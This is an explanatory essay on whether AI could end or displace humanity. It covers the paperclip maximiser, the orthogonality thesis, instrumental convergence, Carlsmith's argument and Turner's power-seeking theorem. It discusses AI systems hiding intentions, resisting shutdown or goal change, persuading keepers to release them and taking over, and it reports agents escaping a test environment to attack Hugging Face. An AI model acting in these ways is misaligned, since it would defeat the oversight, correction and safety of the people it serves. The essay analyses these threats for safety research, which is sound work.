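# Could AI end or displace humanity? The extinction argument and the worry about value drift

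## What do extinction, displacement and value drift mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day end the human species or displace it from its current position. Writers have considered this possibility since the nineteenth century, and many computer scientists have come to take it seriously over the past decade or so. Other people worry more that humanity might survive, in large numbers and perhaps in comfort, under machines that act on a distorted copy of human values or settle questions about human lives by arithmetic.

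Much of the vocabulary doesn't distinguish between these worries. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the main arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) use "catastrophic risk" for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Two people could agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk in this sense even if one expects everyone to die and the other expects everyone to survive with no say in anything.

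### Six terms

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. If an AI system released engineered diseases that killed everyone except the people on one remote island, humanity would not be extinct unless those people died too.

*Existential catastrophe* is a broader term than extinction. It means the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which nobody recovers, or a bad order that nobody can undo. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to watch and indoctrinate its subjects so well that no revolt ever succeeded would qualify, even if it killed no one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the idea, defined it in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings. Under that definition, if machines replaced people and went on to build something splendid, one could still argue that no existential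 catastrophe had taken place, even though every human being would be dead.

*Disempowerment* is people's permanent loss of the ability to steer their collective future, whether or not they survive. Suppose AI systems ran the armies, courts and central banks of every country, people lived well, and no election or strike could change anything important. That is disempowerment. (A government that loses control of its systems for a month and then gets it back has had a crisis, which is a different thing.)

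*Displacement* means that AI systems take over the roles, resources or standing that people now hold. A shipping company displaces its staff if it hands its bookkeeping to AI, then its sales, and finally its management. The term covers everything from cases like this to the replacement of humanity.

In a *takeover*, AI systems seize control against human wishes in a fairly short time. Bales and colleagues suggest that this could happen because software is easy to copy. Capable systems could soon become very numerous, and if the copies cooperated, their numbers alone might let them seize a great deal of power. The same survey also considers people who give power away because the systems do useful work, as when a military hands its drones to AI. That is displacement, but it could become a takeover if people tried to take the drones back and the systems resisted.

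*Misalignment*, a possible cause of these outcomes, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people in general, want. In the standard small example, the designers of a system that played a boat-racing video game rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system steered the boat in circles, collecting points without end. The definition leaves open whose wants count. A system that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with him but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

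Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out. Cattle and dogs are numerous but have no influence over the future of their species, and people could end up in a similar position. A disaster could also kill most people and leave the survivors in charge. Just over eight billion people are alive today. If 99 percent of them died, more than eighty million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. This would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors managed to rebuild.

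### Where an AI system's goals come from

A modern AI system gets its goals from training, not from a programmer who writes them down. The system is a very large collection of numbers, which developers adjust by training. The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers then shape their behaviour with feedback. A central technique for this is reinforcement learning, in which, as Bales and colleagues explain, the designer does not specify how to carry out a task. The system attempts the task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and the training process modifies the system to do better next time, over many rounds. The system can learn the wrong goal because the reward was wrong, as it was for the boat, or because the training situations were too narrow. In one experiment that the survey describes, a system learned to gather virtual apples while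 avoiding monsters. It also learned to collect shields, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Its behaviour among the monsters would have given little hint of the problem. Researchers can look at the numbers inside a system and sometimes tie a few of them to particular concepts, but they cannot yet reliably identify its goals this way, so they mostly have to infer them from behaviour.

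### Value drift, in a broad sense

*Value drift* usually means that values change over time. For example, a young radical may become a cautious homeowner, or a society that tolerated slavery may come to condemn it. When the goals of one AI system change over time, the narrower term is *goal drift*.

Here *value drift* covers any gap between the values AI acts on and those people hold or would endorse, with people still alive, even if the AI's values never change. A system may learn the wrong values in training, as the shield collector did on a tiny scale, and keep them. It may also start with good values and change later. For example, an AI administrator might run a pension fund for twenty years, revising its own instructions as it goes, and end up protecting the fund's balance at the pensioners' expense.

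A system may instead reduce values to *cold calculation*, which means deciding about people by a sum or a fixed rule that gives no weight to rights, consent or context. A hospital program would be doing this if it gave no weight to a patient's objection and stopped his treatment because the same drugs would add more years of life elsewhere. The program may be doing exactly what its makers asked. In that case, the problem is what they asked for, and retraining the program to follow the sum more faithfully would make things worse.

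The words "or would endorse" are there because people's values change too. An AI system that copied the prevailing morality of 1800 and enforced it forever would keep its values fixed while everyone else tried to change theirs. This is called *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it.

With those terms in hand, it is possible to sort the outcomes by who is alive, who decides, and whose values prevail.

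| Outcome | Who is alive | Who decides | Whose values prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control | Nearly everyone | People | People's, which can still change |
| Mass death, then recovery | A small fraction of humanity | The survivors | The survivors' |
| Value drift under nominal human control | Nearly everyone | People on paper, AI systems in practice | A distorted or simplified version of people's |
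| AI-backed dictatorship | Most people | A small group of people | That group's, possibly for good |
| Benevolent guardianship | Nearly everyone | AI systems | People's, as the systems interpret them |
| Gradual displacement | Most people, at least at first | AI systems, by one handover after another | Uncertain: perhaps whatever competition rewards |
| Takeover with survivors | Some or most people | AI systems | The AI systems' |
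| Takeover and extinction | No one | AI systems | The AI systems' |
| Willing succession | No biological humans; machine minds, some of them perhaps copies of people | The machine minds | Theirs, with some human inheritance |

The rows simplify reality, and one outcome can turn into another. A gradual displacement, for example, might end in extinction or in something close to guardianship. The columns still help to tell claims apart. The first shows whether extinction has happened. The second shows whether people have been disempowered, provided that the loss is permanent. The third shows value drift, which applies only if the first column shows that people still exist. Existential catastrophe has no row of its own, because it depends on how much the outcome destroys and on whether anyone can reverse it.

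### From Butler to the autumn of 2026

The early versions of the idea were mostly about displacement. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler proposed that human choice acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals, so people are breeding their own successors. He did not expect the successors to kill anyone. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off, because machines need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. Butler saw that this dependence would protect people only until machines could reproduce by themselves, a prospect he thought very remote. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

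Butler reworked the letter into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had the novel in mind in a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon surpass human powers. At some stage, he said, one should "expect the machines to take control". He supposed that people would still be around and would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

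The British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could make the change sudden. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless wrote in the abstract of the same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), that human survival depends on building one early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to an autobiographical fragment quoted in the New Statesman (2023). He compared people to lemmings and now thought international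 competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

The roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw the end of human dominance and welcomed it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an essay adapted from the book, describes how people might join the machines. A robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a computer simulation, and removes the tissue, until the mind is running in a machine and the old body dies. In the book, the human race is "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but Moravec denied that this would be oblivion. He thought the handover would be complete once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, the same condition that had reassured Butler. Moravec's future is hard to fit to the definitions. If everybody had the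 operation, the species would be gone, but whether every human being had died would depend on whether the copy in the machine is still the patient.

Butler's machines were kindly masters and Moravec's were heirs, but Bostrom described one that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect. His 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI included the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued more generally that a machine far more capable than people in virtually every field would be hard to control, might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, and could take over the world to achieve its goals.

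On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It presented a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

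The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately short. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might open up discussion and let the worried see how many others shared their view. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Because the statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, people who disagree about nearly everything else can sign it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but they reveal little about what those experts thought would happen. Related terms were also used inconsistently. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "disempowerment" among the *immediate* risks of AI, next to misinformation, so he can hardly have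 meant a permanent loss of humanity's power to steer its future.

The public alarm of autumn 2026 followed a cyberattack by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July that it had been attacked, and later that month OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, having escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the company, responded by putting the chance above ten percent for the next ten years, though he called the risk from existing models low. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it acknowledged in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential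 risks to humanity".

Others in the field soon backed the warning, and the discussion again blurred extinction with disempowerment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, who now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but Christiano's words describe disempowerment, and someone could accept them and still expect humanity to survive.

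## How could a harmless goal end in human extinction?

Writers on AI risk use the paperclip maximiser to explain how a very capable machine could kill everyone without malice and without breaking down.

### The story and its variants

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warns readers not to expect human motives in a superintelligence, his term for a machine that far outperforms people in nearly every field. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers could build such a machine by making a big mistake when designing its goals. The machine would then turn the whole Earth, and after that more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't describe anyone dying, but turning the whole planet into factories would leave no room for farms or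 people. In the same paragraph, he raises the value-drift worry that a similar mistake could produce a "false utopia", which looks good to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had earlier suggested a similar case. A program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The program could stop once it had a proof, but the amount of computing needed is uncertain, and more computing would always improve its chances.

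In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that an AI pursuing some goal redirects most resources to infrastructure, at our expense. Its examples include the Riemann machine, the paperclip maximiser, and an AI that has to make only ten paperclips and still goes wrong.

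Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, also used paperclips in a message to a mailing list in March 2003. He wrote that making them without end seems stupid to us only because we have a full human morality. *Squiggle Maximizer*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, credits him with the first mention of the example. It reports that he now says he meant a machine whose builders wanted some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human being, much as the shield collector in the earlier experiment came to value shields. Many people thought instead that someone had told the machine to make paperclips, and concluded that people should give machines better orders. The article therefore replaces paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which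 nobody would order. Careful wording protects against a foolish order, but it doesn't help if training produces a goal that nobody asked for.

### What makes the paperclips dangerous

Bostrom's paperclip story needs a machine with a limitless goal, indifference to people, and enough power to act. A real paperclip company might like to sell as many paperclips as it can, but it is limited by the number of customers and the cost of steel. Bostrom's machine has no customers, and a trillion paperclips serve its goal better than a billion, so it is never finished.

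A machine that was merely indifferent to people could still kill them all. People occupy land and their bodies contain atoms that it could use, and because they might switch it off, it would have a reason to disable them first. (The next section discusses whether most goals would supply such a reason, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds.) If the machine cared even modestly about human lives, it might leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids instead.

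Bostrom also thought that the first superintelligence might have no rival in power. It could develop weapons capable of disarming a nuclear state, and it could kill other agents, persuade them or block them. Even on an isolated computer with only a text connection, it might talk its keepers into letting it out. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cited for this was a role-playing exercise in which Yudkowsky played the AI, so it mainly showed that one person can sometimes talk another into something. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay on Bostrom's 2014 book for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, explains that power matters so much because even a minor error in the machine's goals can be disastrous if the machine has a decisive advantage over everyone else.

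*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) disputes that an AI could gain such an advantage quickly. It uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how fast an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself, and rejects the extinction scenario on that ground. But a machine doesn't have to rewrite itself to become powerful. *Squiggle Maximizer* describes a heavily automated society in which the first AI of roughly human ability takes over the rest with a fairly narrow trick. Limits on self-improvement would make a sudden takeover less plausible, but they would not rule out a takeover of this kind.

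### One million paperclips and no more

Telling the machine to make one million paperclips and then stop may not make the goal safe. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) recounts the argument that the machine, having made its million, could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, and would eventually convert the entire solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

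Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the machine scores 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score, which here is simply the probability that the million exist. It has made its paperclips and is 99.99 percent sure of the number, so its expected score is 0.9999. It can now stop, or it can count again and replace any that are missing. (The replacing matters. Counting alone would tell the machine how things stand, but wouldn't make the million any more likely to exist.)

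Suppose each recount, with repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first raises the machine's confidence to 99.999 percent and its expected score to 0.99999, a gain of 0.00009. The next recount adds 0.000009, and the one after that 0.0000009. Stopping adds nothing, so if the machine loses nothing by using resources, it never stops counting, even though all the recounts it could ever make would add no more than 0.0001 in total.

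Now suppose resources do cost something. Let the completed million be worth $1,000,000 to the machine, and charge it $1 for every recount.

| Recount | Confidence before | Confidence after | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.99% | 99.999% | $90.00 | +$89.00 |
| Second | 99.999% | 99.9999% | $9.00 | +$8.00 |
| Third | 99.9999% | 99.99999% | $0.90 | −$0.10 |

The machine recounts twice and stops. It stops whenever nine-tenths of its remaining doubt, multiplied by the value of the goal, is less than what it would lose by recounting again. Each recount is worth a tenth of the one before, so even if the goal were worth a thousand times as much, the machine would stop after only three more recounts.

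It is harder to make sure that the machine counts all the resources it uses and the harm it does. If it counts only the electricity it is billed for, then seizing a power station adds nothing to its total, and neither does the harm to the people who depended on that station. An order to stop at 99.99 percent certainty would also end the recounting, but the machine could still do something drastic to reach that level. Capping the number of paperclips therefore does little to protect people unless the machine also counts harm to them against a plan.

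### Could anything so clever want something so pointless?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, formulated in a 2012 paper, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If so, a machine could be intelligent enough to conquer the solar system and still want only to make paperclips, though many people's first reaction is that it would see they aren't worth it. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph and a possible mind at almost every point. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a brilliant machine whose goal is to be stupid. Bostrom points out that an evolved creature, even an alien one, would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, whereas an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island.

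The orthogonality thesis uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill in finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for extinction also needs a broader one. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only with a different meaning of "intelligence" in each. A machine that escaped human control would need *general* intelligence, which is more of the kind people have. The claim about goals is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve a goal that is already fixed.

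A chess program illustrates Müller and Cannon's argument. Existing programs play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about that world and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing its opponents would help. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind capable of this couldn't go a little further and question whether winning is so important. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds.

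Häggström (2021) replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but asks what standard it would use. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is deciding whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It still has its old goal while it decides, so it would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep that goal. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003 with an analogy to friendship, saying that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

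An AI that normally protects its goal may sometimes have reason to change it. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to make ecology its goal instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, it will get a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser changes its goal at once because doing so leads to more paperclips.

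Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent player of the board game Go could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to believe the claim about the moon, because that claim is false. If "bad" only means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone would not change the number of wins, then the claim that killing everyone would be bad is also false.

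But perhaps "bad" means more than that. Häggström acknowledges that we could expect the maximiser to reform if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, and philosophers dispute all three parts, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it relies on stable final goals, which might be impossible if the Tall Order were true. Even then, it might not save us. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

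Häggström has the stronger argument if a machine has only one final goal. People usually revise a goal by weighing it against other things they care about, and such a machine has nothing else to weigh. But capable machines may not be like this. Bostrom's 2003 argument for stable goals applies to a machine with "a clearly identified top goal", and he noted that human beings may not have one. He recommended giving superintelligence such a goal so that a friendly machine would stay friendly. The language models built since then don't seem to have one.

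### Machines that know what we mean

Programmers have long wanted machines that could grasp their intentions. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which tried to work out what the user had intended after an error. Today's language models usually understand an instruction the way the speaker meant it, so the paperclip story can look dated. AI Frontiers adds that they don't appear to be maximisers. They learned by imitating people, so their goals seem vaguely human, and it is hard to picture one using up the world to keep counting the same pile of paperclips.

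The argument over what this proves goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In its central example, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and a wish-granting device throws her out of it. Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* sets out an objection that many people now make. They say the essay made it sound very hard to get a machine to understand common sense, but this turned out to be pretty easy. They argue that language models are now "safe-ish genies" that do what people intend, so MIRI's researchers should be less worried than they were.

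They answer, as Barnett also explains, that they never doubted a machine could understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Yudkowsky later made the same point in a note added to his essay, saying that the complexity of human values matters because of what a superintelligence would have to *want*.

A person can understand a value without being motivated by it. A historian, for example, can know every rule of a religious fast without observing it. A chatbot's excellent answers in an ethics exam are therefore weak evidence about what it would do with real power. But Barnett's objection also rests on how language models behave. They mostly interpret instructions correctly and then carry them out as intended. A machine that understood people without caring what they wanted would have no obvious reason to follow their instructions, unless obedience served some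 other goal.

The order in which models learn may also help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models have to understand human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, because their training starts with a vast amount of human writing. He grants that a model could understand these concepts without being motivated by them. Still, when developers later try to train a model to be honest, they can build on the idea of honesty it already has. This may make it less likely that training misses its target and produces something arbitrary, as it does in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story.

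Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are not reassured by this result. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how ChatGPT says nobody should egg on psychotic people and then does so itself. They argue that a language model moves between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that selects them, which nobody knows how to aim at one chosen concept. The example is a good reason not to take a model's professed values at face value. It also fits poorly with the paperclip maximiser, since a system that changes character between conversations is hardly pursuing one goal single-mindedly.

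Newer training methods could make models more single-minded. Developers now train models to imitate human text, then reward long chains of reasoning that reach answers a computer can check, for example in mathematics. A May 2025 article in AI Frontiers compares this second phase with the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that can look alien to people, and warns that it may cause human-like goals to drift. More than a year later, OpenAI's agents, which also ran on language models, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face despite their command of human concepts.

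### From possible to likely

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of exaggerating the danger by switching between two claims. Bostrom's arguments support the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee decent motives, but these writers treat them as support for the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent AI is likely to be hostile.

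The paperclip maximiser supports the modest claim well. The idea of a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips contains no evident contradiction, and unless something like the Tall Order is true, such a machine could exist. Bostrom has said that he doesn't expect this scenario to happen. AI Frontiers explains that people have reached the stronger claim by treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, relatively few of which are compatible with human survival. But developers don't draw goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet we learn very little from this about what a woman will type when she writes to her bank. Like her, developers are aiming at something, and their systems start from human writing.

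She might still get one digit of an account number wrong. Usually she or the bank notices, and the money comes back. In Bostrom's story, the machine is too powerful for anyone to correct the mistake, but we can't learn from the story how likely that is.

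## Do most goals give an AI reason to seek power over people?

The paperclip machine is dangerous because of one peculiar goal, which nobody plans to give a machine. The case for extinction would be much stronger if nearly every goal led to the same behaviour, because it wouldn't depend on guessing what a future AI will want. Proponents of the *instrumental convergence* thesis try to show this by arguing that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants only because they help it achieve something else.

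The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). According to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Omohundro thought we could expect an AI to want to survive, keep its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we knew nothing about its ultimate aims. Bostrom gave a more careful version in 2012. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list is similar to Omohundro's but adds better technology.

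The case for survival is the simplest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom wrote much about power itself, but Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of the items they list are forms of power. Survival, resources, information and intelligence all make an agent better able to get what it wants.

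### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith built the thesis into a longer argument, first in a 2021 report and again in a 2025 book chapter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and *agentic*, meaning that they make plans and act on them in pursuit of goals.
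2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow to the point of disempowering humanity completely.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's own version of the argument, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so he can give each a probability and multiply them to get the probability that all six are true. None of the premises mentions extinction, so someone could accept all six and still expect people to go on living under AI control.

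Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with nearly any goal, a misaligned system will probably have a reason to seek it. Developers will also struggle to find a goal that is useful to them but that power wouldn't help achieve. The other premises rest mostly on different grounds. For example, an engineer might reject premise 1, and a philosopher who thinks our machine successors would be wiser than we are might reject premise 6. But premises 5 and 6 do depend on how *much* power the systems would seek, which the usual statements of the thesis leave vague.

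### Wanting money and robbing a bank

Thorstad separates three claims that most writers treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The strongest, which Carlsmith's argument requires, is that they would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

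Bostrom's 2012 definition moves from the weakest claim to the middle one in a single sentence. Thorstad uses his own case to show what is wrong with this. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

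Even an agent with no scruples may do better by pursuing its goal directly than by seeking power first. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or accumulate resources would delay the delivery. Similarly, being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth to him, and he would probably fail.

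Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks of gaining power are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer works for scruples, which don't get weaker as an agent gets more capable. It is less convincing for time and effort, because almost any agent with a job to do has a use for them, and a more capable agent would need less of both to gain the same amount of power.

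### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad presents a simplified version of their model, in which an agent moves among a finite number of *states*, and its actions determine which state comes next. Each state has a *reward*, a number that measures how much the agent values being there. The full list of rewards, the *reward function*, represents the agent's goal.

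Rewards in the future count for less. The model multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it is one step away and about 0.35 when it is ten steps away. The value of a state s, written V*(s), is the largest discounted total that an agent starting there can collect. Turner and colleagues then define power as

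Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because power concerns what the agent can do next. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by probability. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

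For example, suppose an agent must choose one of n doors, each leading to a state in which it will stay forever. One of these states is shutdown. Each state's reward is drawn independently at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Every state then has the same chance of having the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/n.

At the starting point, the agent will choose the door with the highest reward, M, and receive M at every later step. The discounted total is γM + γ²M + γ³M and so on, which adds up to γM / (1 − γ). Multiplying by the fraction in the formula leaves M, so the agent's power at the starting point is the average value of M. The chance that all n rewards are below some number x is xⁿ, so the average of the highest reward is n/(n + 1). The agent's power is therefore 1/2 with one door and 9/10 with nine.

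The last column of the table uses a different kind of goal, in which each state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. An agent that breaks ties at random still picks shutdown with probability 1/n.

| Number of doors | Chance that the agent picks shutdown | Power, if rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power, if one state in a thousand is worth 1 and the rest 0 |
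|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.909 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.990 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.632 |

The two agents avoid shutdown equally often, but they differ greatly in how much they would give up for more options. Going from 100 doors to 1,000 increases the power of the agent with evenly spread rewards by less than 0.01, so it wouldn't risk much to get the extra doors. The same step increases power by more than 0.5 for the agent looking for a rare prize. An agent can therefore be likely to avoid shutdown but have very little reason to seek more power.

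Turner and colleagues take a reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards, so they don't have to assume that rewards are drawn at random in any particular way. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, a state A at 1 and a state B at 0. These numbers can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so four of the six favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem uses "most reward functions" in this sense. Whatever probabilities we start with over a finite set of reward functions, at least as many rearrangements favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer.

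One state has more options than another, in this sense, if the futures reachable from it include a copy of those reachable from the other, with some states relabelled. Turner and colleagues prove that the state with more options has at least as much power as the other on most reward functions. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures is at least as likely to be the best action, provided the agent can't reach either set another way. In these models, shutdown is usually a single state that leads only to itself, so it has about as few options as a state can have.

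They concluded that such agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjectured that, when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. That conjecture is much closer to what Carlsmith needs, but they didn't prove it.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad calls his first challenge *premise shifting*. Carlsmith has to show that AI systems would pursue goals that lead to human disempowerment. As Thorstad reads it, the theorem supports a later step, that a system pursuing such goals would probably resist being switched off. This is a good answer to anyone who says we could simply switch the system off, but it gives no reason to think that the system would pursue those goals.

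A defender of the theorem can reply that it also applies to agents without hostile plans. An AI whose goal is to keep parcels moving through a warehouse also has a reason to avoid shutdown. If the only sure way to prevent shutdown were to control everyone who might switch it off, this harmless goal would lead it to disempower people. But the AI might have easier ways to stay on, such as keeping a copy of itself elsewhere or becoming too useful to turn off. And as Thorstad points out, an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

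"Power" in the theorem also means something different from power over people. An agent that wants to save the whales gains power in Turner's sense whenever it becomes better able to save them. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings he asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Tarsney adds that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Misaligned AI systems and people may well be in that position, so the example is only mildly reassuring.

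Thorstad's second challenge redesigns the choice the agent faces. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose we replace the shutdown door in the ten-door case with ninety doors that each lead to a slightly different way of counting sheep. Ninety of the ninety-nine doors are now harmless, and an agent with random rewards will choose one of them about 91 percent of the time.

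Defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which gives the problem an easy solution. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this second response but thinks it undermines the original argument that shutdown is unlikely because it is one state among many. If ninety states can count as one, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

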